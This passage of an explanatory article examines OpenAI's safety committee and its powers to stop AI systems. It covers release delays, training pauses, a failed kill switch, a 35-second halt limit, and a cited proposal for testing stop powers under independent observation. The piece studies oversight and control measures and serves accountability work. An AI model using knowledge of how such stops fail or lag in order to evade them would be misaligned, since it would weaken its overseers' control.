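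The listing did not prevent the August pause, which came two months after the filing. Investors may prefer a company to deal with a dangerous fault before they buy its shares. But they can more easily accept a pause after a public disaster than a long delay over a risk that has not yet caused harm.

The staff may also be more supportive of the committee than they were of the earlier board. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition for slower development. In 2023, more than 700 had signed a letter against a board that some of them thought would destroy the company. Signing a petition is easy, and nobody knows how many signatories would support a delay that reduced the value of their shares. Even so, a committee that wanted to slow down could now point to hundreds of employees who had asked for something similar.

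### Has anyone tried the stop?

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes three questions for judging whether such powers are real: who inside a company can stop an AI system, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI develops faster than anyone can check it. An acceptable answer names a responsible person and a date, gives a number that others can measure, and describes a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has neither used nor tested a stop in this way should say so.

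OpenAI has at least three kinds of stop, with different records:

| Stop | Who can use it | What is known about its use |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | The SSC | Two formal requests before the incidents, and other delays while it waited for information |
| Pausing training | Management, and perhaps the SSC | Pauses in August and from 20 September to 1 October |
| Halting a running job | Staff and automated systems | Staff chose not to in June, the kill switch failed in September, and the limit has been 35 seconds since November |

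The committee's power over releases partly passes the test, because a named person, Kolter, gave a number under oath. But no independent observer is known to have watched the committee use that power, and nobody has publicly tested it against managers who want to go ahead with a release.

Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against judging supervision by the number of stops. Frequent stops can mean that supervision is careful, or that the work reaching the supervisor is bad. They think it is more informative to count the decisions that changed after a challenge. Kolter came close to reporting this when he said that requests for more data often delayed a model, but he gave no figure and did not say whether the data changed anyone's mind.

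One of their demands, a named individual behind each decision, does not suit a board well. They admire rocket launches, where one "no-go" is enough to stop the launch, but directors decide by majority vote. A single worried member of the SSC therefore cannot stop a model unless the committee has given that member the power. The committee could grant that power for short periods. Kolter or Christiano could, for example, hold a model for 72 hours while the others met, which would do the company little harm if the concern turned out to be mistaken.

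On 12 September Altman publicly committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The dismissed researchers fear that the company will use their case to limit that access. Rosenbacke and colleagues support such access but point out that an evaluator can only warn or publish. They propose a supervisor inside each laboratory who could halt a short list of actions. A common fund would pay the supervisor, and the company could not dismiss the person. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that nothing yet proves this would work.

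The SSC could test how quickly it can stop a model without any new law. It could order staff to halt an unimportant training job, with an outside evaluator watching, and record the time from Kolter's message to the model's last output. The 35-second limit covers only the final step. In the summer, most of OpenAI's delay came much earlier, in the eight weeks before anyone understood what the first team had observed. The committee could test that stage too, by having someone plant a harmless warning sign in an internal test and measuring how long the sign takes to reach a director.
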